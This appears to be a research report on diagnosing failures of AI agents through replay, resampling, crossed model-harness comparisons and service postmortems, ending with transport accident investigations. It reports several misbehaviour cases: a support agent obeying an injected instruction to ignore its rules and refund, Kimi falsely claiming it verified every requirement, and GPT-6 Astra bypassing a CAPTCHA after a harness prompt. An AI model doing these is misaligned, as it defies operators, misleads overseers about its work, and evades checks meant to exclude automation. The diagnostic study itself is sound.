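Replacing a tool result tests whether corrupted input caused the failure. Suppose the harness cut off the web page too early in the search for the bridge's opening year, and reruns with the recorded page fail 95% of the time. If restoring the missing text reduces the failure rate to 10%, the truncated page caused the failure.

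Switching the model tests the learned component. If the agent still fails 95% of the time with the full page, but another model fails only 10% of the time with the same text, the original model probably handles such pages badly. This test can mislead when the text is incomplete. A newer model might answer correctly because its training data included the bridge's 1936 opening date, which would hide the fault in the harness.

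Engineers can also introduce faults through tool results. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' responses. Five agent configurations passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool malfunctioned, but under half of those in which it returned bad data.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends testing whether the context is at fault by keeping all earlier steps fixed and editing only what the model sees at one decision. In a full rerun, later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

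### When a harmless step seems to matter

Resampling, which lets the same model choose the step again, doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But the agent also has to redo every later step, which can make a harmless step look important.

In a hypothetical bridge search, a manager agent words the request, a search agent reads the page and reports a year, and a writing agent submits that year. The wording makes no difference, the search agent reports the wrong year 60% of the time, and the writing agent always copies what it receives. The recorded run failed.

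| Step resampled | Later steps also redrawn | Failure rate | Drop from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Reading and submission | 60% | 40 points |
| 2. Reading | Submission | 60% | 40 points |
| 3. Submission | None | 100% | 0 points |

The request seems to matter as much as the reading, but only because resampling it gives the search agent another try. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* therefore places the cause at the last step whose resampling still changes the outcome, if the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. In this example, the method correctly picks step 2.

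The rule identifies the last step at which the run could still be saved, which may come after the original error. Suppose a checking agent replaces the writer. It misses a wrong year 90% of the time and never rejects a right one. Resampling the check gives a failure rate of 90%, and resampling the search agent's reading gives 54%. The rule now assigns the fault to the checking agent, although rerunning the search agent saves far more runs.

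More reruns can also change which step is blamed. If resampling a late step saves one run in twenty, the interval will almost never exclude zero after 20 reruns, but nearly always will after 200. The diagnosis then shifts to that step, although the agent has not changed.

Comparing reruns from neighbouring steps gives more information. If we keep the search agent's original answer and rerun only the check, the pipeline fails 90% of the time, so the check accounts for 10 points. If we rerun both, it fails 54% of the time, so the search agent's reading accounts for another 36 points. The request accounts for none.

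Resampling also misses systematic mistakes. If the search agent misread this page on every attempt, every rerun would fail and no step would show an effect. An engineer would have to insert a correct answer or change the model to find the fault.

### Tests with planted causes

Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes. In one case, the second of three steps decided the outcome, and the latest-step rule identified it.

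In another case, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. A Shapley calculation gave these steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step about zero. The total was 0.909, against an exact value of 0.91. Resampling one step at a time overstated the total, as single repairs do when both faults are necessary. The latest-step rule would name only the second of the two steps.

These cases were simple models whose probabilities Shah chose. They show that the calculations work when a run behaves as the theory assumes, but they are not evidence that the method finds causes in real agents. Shah also demonstrates the method on a customer-support agent that obeys a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The method attributes the failure to the decision to refund, one step before the refund itself. That answer is sensible, but it comes from a single demonstration with simulated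 tools.

### Inserting a corrected step

Other methods replace a suspect action with a better one. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write three corrected versions of each step, and treats that step as responsible if any version turns the failure into a success.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first divides a run into trials, each with a plan and the steps that carry it out. A model guesses what went wrong in each trial and rewrites the plan or an instruction to one of the agents. The system then runs from that point three times for each change. The table shows the results of both methods.

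| Study | Tasks | Cases tested | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonagiri and colleagues | School mathematics | 330 failed runs | 52.4% of runs |
| | Programming | 488 failed runs | 41.2% of runs |
| | Difficult web questions | 146 failed runs | 21.9% of runs |
| | Medical web questions | 335 failed runs | 44.5% of runs |
| Ma and colleagues | Web tasks from AssistantBench | 72 trials | 17.6% of reruns |
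| | Mixed tasks from GAIA | 99 trials | 17.6% of reruns |
| | Easier tasks from GAIA | 63 trials | 27.5% of reruns |
| | Mathematics from GSMPlus | 198 trials | 49.0% of reruns |

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but only the 201 programming repairs were tested by running the corrected code. For the other 354, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. The model proposing corrections was also given the correct answer and told not to use it directly. In a smaller test on the difficult web questions, withholding the answer reduced the share of successful proposals from 63% to 41%.

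A high repair rate doesn't show that a method can locate faults. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that let the model criticize and rewrite its whole solution repaired 80.3% of failures, nearly twice CausalFlow's rate. CausalFlow's edits were smaller, which makes them easier to interpret.

DoVer counts a guess as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two reruns but make little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model had guessed that a browsing agent couldn't find a file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing.

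On the two harder sets of tasks, 58% and 67% of the guesses remained inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. For example, one agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page. After the researchers added this tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer solved three of these cases.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use corrections to produce training labels. A model given the solution corrects one step at a time, starting with the first, and reruns the task after each correction. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. They also damage single steps in successful runs and keep the runs that then fail. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent systems and six datasets.

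A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on most of these runs, found the labelled step in 20.7% of the long runs in the Who&When benchmark and 37.3% of the short ones without being given the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 19.0% and 38.8%, respectively.

Chance can make these training labels wrong. In the three-step bridge search, correcting the harmless request would lead to success 40% of the time, and the procedure would then label the request as the cause. A damaged run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the damage.

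### Would the run have recovered anyway?

A fair test of a correction needs a control. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores the same state twice. The agent continues from one copy after a corrected action and from the other after its original action, five times each. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

In one study, agents handled refunds and product recalls in a simulated back office. For each of 62 failures, a diagnosing model received the whole run and chose one step and one replacement action. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the weakest raised it by 32.3. With only 62 failures, none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For five of the failures, no model found a repair.

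As a control, Canale and Soulis chose a step at random and repeated the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, those successes would have looked like repairs. The rate was this high even though they had already excluded failures from which the agent often recovered when it restarted at its first irreversible action.

Recovery also depended on the step's position in the run. At the steps the diagnosing models chose, the original action led to success 19% of the time in the first quarter of a run and never at the final step, although recovery did not fall steadily between those points. The redrawing problem therefore occurs in real agents too.

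None of the success rates in the table above is adjusted for this kind of recovery. Ma and colleagues tried two methods that criticize and revise the final answer, and neither repaired any of 26 failures. But neither method continued the run from the same step without changing it.

Some failures may be due only to chance. Canale and Soulis gave a stronger agent 210 attempts at similar tasks and found only three failures that recurred on repeated attempts. Even in those three, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time when it continued from its original action.

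### A repair is not always the cause

Changing a step can make a run succeed without correcting what went wrong. In the study by Luan and colleagues, one agent system had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages it extracted lacked the weather records. A restart produced the accepted answer, 30%, although the records were still missing. According to its output, the system had relied on general historical patterns instead.

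Several changes can also make the same failed run succeed. In one back-office failure, most of the diagnosing models rewrote an email at step 43, and seven of these rewrites succeeded in all five reruns. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which succeeded in three of five. With the original actions, there was one success from step 43 and none from step 34. Both changes helped, but the reruns don't identify either step as the sole cause.

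In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) certify a set of false claims as the root cause of a failure if correcting them makes a rerun succeed. They repaired 65 of 141 failures of a scientific agent this way. Their program tries different sets of claims until one works or it runs out of attempts, so each extra attempt is another chance for a rerun to succeed by luck.

Canale and Soulis reply that an operator mainly needs to know whether a correction works. In their example, an agent skips the company's policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or issuing the right refund would repair the run, and they accept both corrections. They acknowledge that research into why agents fail also needs labels for the original error.

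Their reply is convincing when the aim is to rescue the current run. But an engineer usually wants to prevent the next failure as well. Entering the right amount helps one customer, while making the agent read the policy before every refund could help all of them. Engineers can check this by running the changed system on new tasks.

### Restoring the same state

Replay requires the engineer to restore everything that could affect the rest of the run. Hosted language models make this difficult because they can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove random choice. Rounding can change the output because it varies slightly with the number of requests the server processes together. Shah found that a local model replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

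Engineers can rerun an agent from a chosen step by replaying the recorded outputs of earlier steps instead of calling the model again. Luan and colleagues did this and reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. The model and its tools still run live after the chosen step. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but rejected it in the replay because the site had received too many requests.

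Tools that change the outside world also make reruns harder. An engineer can't unsend an email, and repeating a refund could pay the customer twice. Simulated tools prevent such harm, but the results then depend on how closely the simulated tools match the real ones. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that a text log is not enough to restore hidden state, so engineers also need snapshots of the environment and its random seeds.

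Even a simulated environment can be hard to restore. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, without calling a language model. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches this removed were in text about when login tokens expired, and the database changes and test results usually matched even without the reset.

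Restored runs can match on all three checks and still differ. Liu and Lu restored one run in two ways, both of which passed, then sent the same password-reset request to each copy. The responses were identical, but the databases ended up with different entries because the random-number generators were in different states. Giving both generators the same seed removed the difference.

### The price and the judge

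Testing every step of a long run takes a lot of computing. For a run of 145 steps, the median length in LongRCA Bench, 20 reruns from every step would take about 212,000 agent steps if each rerun also ended at step 145. By comparison, all the continuations in the back-office study took 39,451 steps. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents because larger ones would have needed 10 to 100 times as much computing.

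Short tasks are much cheaper. The main CausalFlow experiments cost about $85 in model fees, including the original runs, or about 5 cents per repair for programming and 51 cents for difficult web questions. CausalFlow saved money by predicting many outcomes instead of rerunning the tasks. DoVer also required considerable engineering work to add checkpoints to each agent framework.

The outcome of a rerun may depend on a language model's judgment. Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether agents had followed a new instruction and made progress. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 apparent repairs by hand for each set of web questions. Excluding unclear cases, 20 of 22 repairs were genuine for the difficult questions and 25 of 29 for the medical ones. Errors of this size matter when a correction changes the success rate by only a few points. A program that compares the final state with the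 required one, as in the back-office tests, avoids relying on a model's judgment, but someone has to specify the correct result in advance.

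## Was it the model or the software around it?

A rerun can show that changing one step would have saved an agent's run, but this doesn't by itself show whether the language model or its harness was at fault, because they produce every step together. The harness chooses the text that the model reads, so a harness fault can look like bad reasoning in the record, and users often blame the model.

### What a harness does

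Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide the harness's work into six functions. The table gives one possible fault for each.

| Function | What the harness does | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Turns raw results into text for the model | It cuts off an error log before the line that names the error |
| Context | Selects the instructions and history that the model sees | Its summary of earlier steps drops the instruction not to touch the database |
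| Control | Decides when to retry, continue or stop | It sets no time limit, so a hung command blocks the run |
| Act | Turns the model's requests into actions | It misreads a quotation mark in a tool call and runs the wrong command |
| Update | Saves notes and files between steps | It restores an old version of the agent's notes |
| Govern | Enforces permissions and budgets, and hands over the result | It submits the wrong folder |

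Some of these faults do harm only with certain models. A missing time limit doesn't matter if the model sets its own limit on every command, and a strict parser is harmless until a model writes a tool call in a slightly unusual form. An engineer who tests the harness with one model may never see a fault that ruins another model's runs.

### Running every model under every harness

In a crossed comparison, researchers run several models under several harnesses on the same tasks. A model that does badly under every harness is probably weak, and a harness that lowers every model's score is probably at fault. If only one pairing does badly, the problem is in the combination.

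Testing many pairings of model and harness can't show which is at fault unless the same models run under different harnesses. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found the same kinds of failure in eight pairings and concluded that the weakness was in the models. But each model ran under only one harness. Six ran under Claude Code, and the other two each ran under a different one, so a weakness common to all three harnesses would also fit the results.

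Zhang and colleagues ran each of four models under each of four harnesses on four benchmarks, and ran three of the models on two more benchmarks that include images. They ran each task four times. Including some reference systems and a harder test condition, the study covered 111 settings and produced 52,168 trajectories.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded under two of the harnesses. SWE-bench-45 consists of 45 software repairs that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour. LOCA-Bench tests whether an agent can keep track of a very long record while working in several applications.

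| Model | SWE-bench-45, OpenCode | SWE-bench-45, Codex CLI | LOCA-Bench, OpenCode | LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.2 | 36.1 | 31.0 | 50.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 62.8 | 30.6 | 21.0 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 48.9 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 36.3 |

On the repairs, two models did better with OpenCode and two with Codex CLI. MiniMax was far ahead of DeepSeek with OpenCode but behind it with Codex CLI. On LOCA-Bench, all four models did better with Codex CLI.

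### Measuring how well a pair fits

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often a run ended normally and left something the grader could evaluate, whether or not it was correct. They call this the valid completion rate, and use it to measure how far each pairing departs from what the averages predict:

Δ(m,h) = v(m,h) − v(m,·) − v(·,h) + v(·,·)

Here v(m,h) is the rate for model m under harness h, and a dot means an average over all models or all harnesses. The formula extends the earlier two-by-two calculation for blur and a new detector to more models and harnesses. With only two of each, it gives a quarter of the earlier figure.

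On SWE-bench-45, Kimi completed 39.44% of its runs validly under Codex CLI. Kimi's average over the four harnesses was 64.03%, Codex CLI's average over the four models was 76.94%, and the overall average was 81.84%:

39.44 − 64.03 − 76.94 + 81.84 = −19.69 points

Kimi and Codex CLI are each below average, but together they did about 20 points worse than their separate results predict. We can't tell from this gap which of them to change, and its size depends on what else is in the comparison. Without DeepSeek it is −17.6, and for the same pair and the same three models on LOCA-Bench it is +14.4. The average over all six benchmarks is +0.1, so someone reading only a summary table would probably conclude that Kimi and Codex CLI work together normally.

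A run can complete validly and achieve almost nothing. These are Kimi's results on ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work and gives partial credit:

| Harness | Valid completions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12.0 |
| Pi CLI | 99% | 11.9 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70.4 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 58.7 |

An engineer who monitored only crashes and timeouts would choose one of the two worst harnesses. Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause and found that Kimi sometimes announced an action in its reasoning and then sent neither a tool call nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of runs under Pi CLI, 6.75% under Codex CLI and none under the other two harnesses. The missing actions can explain very little of a gap of more than 45 points, although their frequency seems to fit the scores. Under both Pi CLI and Codex CLI, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points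 below the unaffected ones.

### Does the model matter more?

*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks in 55 fields, seems to contradict these results. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) found that with a fixed harness, pass rates varied by 16.8 points across models, from 4.3% to 21.1%. Across harnesses, they varied by 4.9 points with GPT-5.5 (five harnesses) and 7.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 (three harnesses). The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness.

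Part of the difference comes from what Sun and colleagues compared. Some of the models were cheap and weak, while they describe the harnesses as competitive. They also tested many more models than harnesses, and a spread tends to grow as more items are added. The five best models differed by only 7.0 points, about as much as the three harnesses did with Claude.

The tasks matter too. Zhang and colleagues published scores that allow the same comparison with equal numbers of models and harnesses. The next table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of four averages.

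| Benchmark | Between models | Between harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| VitaBench (simulated services) | 21 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench-45 (software repair) | 22 | 18 |
| LOCA-Bench (long records) | 16 | 42 |

The first two rows show a pattern similar to that in *Agents' Last Exam*, and the last row shows the reverse. This is probably because the benchmarks leave different amounts of work to the harness. On VitaBench, the researchers switched off the harnesses' own tools, so every agent acted through the same interface. LOCA-Bench fills the model's context with up to 256,000 tokens (word fragments), so the harness's choice of what to keep matters much more.

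Another crossed study fits this explanation. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same tools and ran each under two harnesses, one associated with the model's family and one shared by all five. Changing the harness moved the success rate by only 2 to 6 points, while the models differed by 23 points under the shared harness. Four models did better under their own harness, and GLM-5.2 did better under the shared one.

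Small average effects can still hide large ones for particular models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the averages for the four main harnesses were within 7 points of one another, while those for the five models spanned 47. These are the numbers of tasks that two of the models solved:

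| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |

Claude solved 17 fewer tasks under PI than under OpenHands, while GPT solved seven more. Li and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the ranking. Only one run of each task counted, though, so Claude's five-task lead under OpenHands could easily be chance. GPT's 19-task lead under PI is too large to be chance. The results clearly show that the gap between the models depends on the harness, but they are weaker evidence that Claude is ever really ahead.

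So the studies don't conflict. A company choosing between a strong and a weak model can expect the model to matter more than the harness on many kinds of task, but an engineer investigating one agent can't assume that its harness matters little, because the average may combine gains for some models with losses for others.

### Errors that never reach the model

Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task under different harnesses to find out why the fit varied. In ten pairs of runs, they found 192 points where something visibly went wrong and the agent could have responded. The model started the response in 180 of them. The outcome usually depended on whether the harness had returned the error in a form the model could use.

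In one pair of runs, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image. Under both harnesses, it started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked the command to quit, so GIMP waited indefinitely. One of the harnesses, PI, sets no default time limit on commands, so the call never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file.

openJiuwen ended the call after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing quit command, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed. It was partly luck that the file existed. But the failure under PI is not evidence that Kimi can't recover from this mistake, because under PI it received no sign that anything was wrong.

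Either a quit command or a time limit would probably have prevented the failure, so it is an interaction fault. PI's lack of a time limit affects GPT-6 Astra less because the model sets its own limit on more than half of its commands.

A harness can also stop a run before the model corrects itself. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had kept sending an edit request without the required text. In one of those 48, Kimi had finished designing a payments program but written no code when OpenHands stopped it. The same design passed under PI and openJiuwen. Kimi sent the malformed requests, but a clearer error message or a warning before the stop might have been enough for it to correct them.

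Better feedback would not help with every failure. Kimi failed 45 of the 63 command-line tasks under openJiuwen, and in 35 of those it claimed in its final report to have verified every requirement. One task was to design a games-console chip whose video output matched a reference exactly. Kimi compared frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its own simulation, found no difference, and reported a perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. openJiuwen had asked Kimi to check its work again, but Kimi repeated the faulty comparison. The harness had no correct reference to provide, so the model's choice of test better explains this failure.

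Li and colleagues replaced whole harnesses, so they did not isolate the effect of any single part. To test the effect of the missing time limit, an engineer could add a 300-second limit to PI, change nothing else, and rerun the tasks.

### Why an average doesn't explain one failure

Kimi K2.7 succeeded in 10.6% of its attempts at the software repairs with Codex CLI and 48.9% with OpenCode. When it fails a repair under Codex CLI, the harness therefore seems the likely cause, but we can't tell from these rates alone whether that particular attempt would have succeeded under OpenCode.

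Of 1,000 hypothetical attempts, each with a definite outcome under each harness, 106 succeed and 894 fail under Codex CLI, while 489 succeed under OpenCode. At most 106 of those 489 also succeed under Codex CLI, so between 383 and 489 of the 894 failed attempts (43% to 55%) would have succeeded under OpenCode. Even with one of the largest harness effects in the study, blaming the harness for a particular failure would be right about half the time.

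A small average difference can understate the harness's effect. On TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general computer tasks, Kimi K3 scored 5.6 points higher with openJiuwen than with PI. It did better with openJiuwen on 22 tasks, worse on 13 and equally well on 85. Some of these 35 differences are chance, but the choice of harness may have determined many more outcomes than the average suggests.

An explanation of a single failure needs to be tested on other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the context. If an agent finished a calculation but never saved the report, the new tasks might involve a database or a spreadsheet and still require a saved file. When at least three such tasks are available, the method attributes the error to the agent's behaviour if it recurs in two-thirds or more of them, and to the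 original task if it never recurs.

Running the same model and harness on new tasks shows whether a failure recurs or was specific to one task, but not whether the model or the harness caused it. To distinguish between them, an engineer could also run the new tasks under a second harness, or replay the failed run from a saved state with one harness function changed.

### When the service itself is faulty

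The serving software sits between the harness and the model. It sends each request to a computer, runs the model there and picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. A fault in this software can make an unchanged model look worse, and the harness's log will show the bad answers but not their cause.

Anthropic had three such faults in August and September 2025 and described them in a public postmortem, which InfoQ (2025) summarized.

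- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A change on August 29 in how Anthropic spread the load made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Anthropic began correcting the routing on September 4.
- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. Anthropic identified the setting and reversed it on September 2.
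- **A compiler bug.** A code change exposed an existing bug in the compiler, the program that translates the serving code for Google's AI chips. It disrupted the step that finds the most probable tokens and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The symptoms differed between hardware platforms and the faults overlapped in time, so users' reports did not point to one cause. Anthropic had identified the root causes by September 12, according to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025).

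Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which keeps the final score up. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the faults.

A routing fault that affects few requests may also be too small to show up in a test score. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a test of 1,000 requests includes about eight misrouted ones. Even if all eight fail, the score falls by less than a point, and chance alone typically moves a score of 80% by more than that. But later messages in a conversation usually went to the same wrong server as the first, so a few users got persistently worse responses while the average barely changed.

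A similar episode in 2026 came from the harness. In March and April, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products.

| Change | Effect | How Anthropic found it | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4: less reasoning by default | Weaker answers | Users complained, and it reversed the change on April 7 | They didn't: tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted for more speed |
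| March 26: delete old reasoning after an idle hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, making Claude forgetful | An investigation of more than a week led to a fix on April 10 | The bug needed a session left idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| April 16: strict word limits in the instructions | Worse code | It removed instructions line by line and ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop | The original, narrower tests showed no loss |

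The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of tests. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic could rule out the models quickly because developers who called them directly, without these products, were unaffected. Customers can make a similar comparison. If the same model answers the same prompts well through another harness or provider, the model is unlikely to be the cause.

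### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its set-up. Zhang and colleagues ran each of LOCA-Bench's 75 tasks four times. MiniMax M3 succeeded in 87.0% of attempts with Codex CLI and in 12.7% with Pi CLI.

Given the 74-point difference, failing a task with one harness doesn't establish that the task is beyond the model. MiniMax solved only 16 of the 75 tasks at least once with Pi CLI, but 70 with Codex CLI. The 87.0% doesn't measure the model alone either, since a harness can contribute part of the solution.

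The set-up also changes the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash was well ahead of MiniMax with Pi CLI, scoring 29.0%, but well behind it with Codex CLI, scoring 50.7%. Comparing MiniMax's score under Codex CLI with DeepSeek's under Pi CLI would give MiniMax a 58-point lead, but its lead is 36 points when both models use Codex CLI.

Testing every model in the same harness makes comparisons fairer, but the choice of harness can still favor one model over another. In Li and colleagues' command-line tests, using PI as the standard would have put GPT far ahead of Claude, while using OpenHands would have put Claude slightly ahead. Testing each model in its own company's harness doesn't guarantee its best score either. On all three of the study's benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra did better in at least one other harness than in OpenAI's Codex.

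A harness can raise a score by prompting behaviour that an operator might not want. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated programs. Under three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the CAPTCHA. Two of those runs ended there and scored zero. openJiuwen twice sent an automatic message telling the model to continue working. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and received full marks.

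## How have accident investigators divided the blame?

Investigators can't rerun an accident the way engineers can repeatedly rerun an AI agent. They start from recorded data, then use simulations and physical tests to estimate what would have happened if one part had behaved differently. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) do this to prevent further accidents. Neither assigns legal blame, but both have to decide which parts of a system contributed to an accident.

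### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dives to a sensor unit and the flight-control code that used its data. No learned component was involved. The unit measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the flight-control computers push the nose down.

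Three units each supplied a value. For most measurements the computers used the median of the three, but two of the angle-of-attack sensors were close together on the right side of the aircraft. In a sideslip both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. The computers therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, and filtered out errors as follows:

1. If either value was too far from the median of all three, the code used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
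2. If the error lasted more than one second, the code rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the code accepted the next values from units 1 and 2 without its usual checks.

Unit 1 began sending false spikes two minutes before the first dive, and the code filtered out nearly all of them. Then one short spike started the 1.2-second wait, and another was present when the wait ended. Unit 1 was reporting 50.6° and unit 2 the correct 2.3°, so the average of the two jumped to 26°, whereas the median would have stayed close to 2.3°. The computers reacted to the average as if the aircraft were about to stall.

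Airbus confirmed this by simulating the flight in stages. The recorded movements of the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, were enough to explain the first dive, which ruled out turbulence as the cause. The pilots' recorded inputs could not have caused those movements, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have, if the second continued for about 0.4 seconds after the wait ended. The engineers found that duration by trying different values until the simulated elevator movement matched the recording.

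Neither unit 1 nor the code accounts for the dive alone. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The code had run for over 28 million flight hours without any other known dive of this kind. This was an interaction fault, because either correct data from unit 1 or code that kept checking after the wait would have prevented the dive.

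The cockpit messages were a poor guide to the faulty part. Just after the first dive, one message reported a pitch fault in flight-control computer 1. The computer's two channels had sampled the spiking data at slightly different times and so disagreed about where the elevators should be. Another message reported a fault in the inertial half of unit 1, but none reported a fault in the air-data half, which had sent the false angles.

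The ATSB never found out what triggered the spikes. The unit's processor had attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, and restarting the unit fixed the problem. The investigators thought it unlikely that a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration or electromagnetic interference had triggered the spikes. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to tell.

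They did conclude that the unit probably had a marginal hardware weakness. More than 8,000 units were in service, yet two of the three known events involved this one. If all the units had been equally likely to fail, the chance of the same unit being involved in two of the three events would have been about 1 in 2,700.

Airbus could correct the code without knowing what triggered the problem, but the unit's manufacturer could only improve the built-in tests so that they were more likely to catch it next time.

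### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

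The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its class and past positions. Several fixed rules turned out to matter:

- Whenever an object's class changed, the code discarded its past positions.
- The code assumed that "other" objects were stationary.
- It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from someone's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.
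- If avoiding a crash needed harder or more sudden braking than set limits allowed, the code suppressed braking for one second. This gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over.
- After that second, the car braked hard only if this would prevent the crash, not to make it less severe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path or action |
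|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
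| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Which part would have saved her?

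For Tempe, the evidence about what a substitution test would show is much better for some parts than for others.

The best evidence concerns Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the woman's walk, the system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also ran a standard Volvo towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber could not simply have left the system on, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

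The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet, although the officer was driving at only 5 mph and presumably knew where to look.

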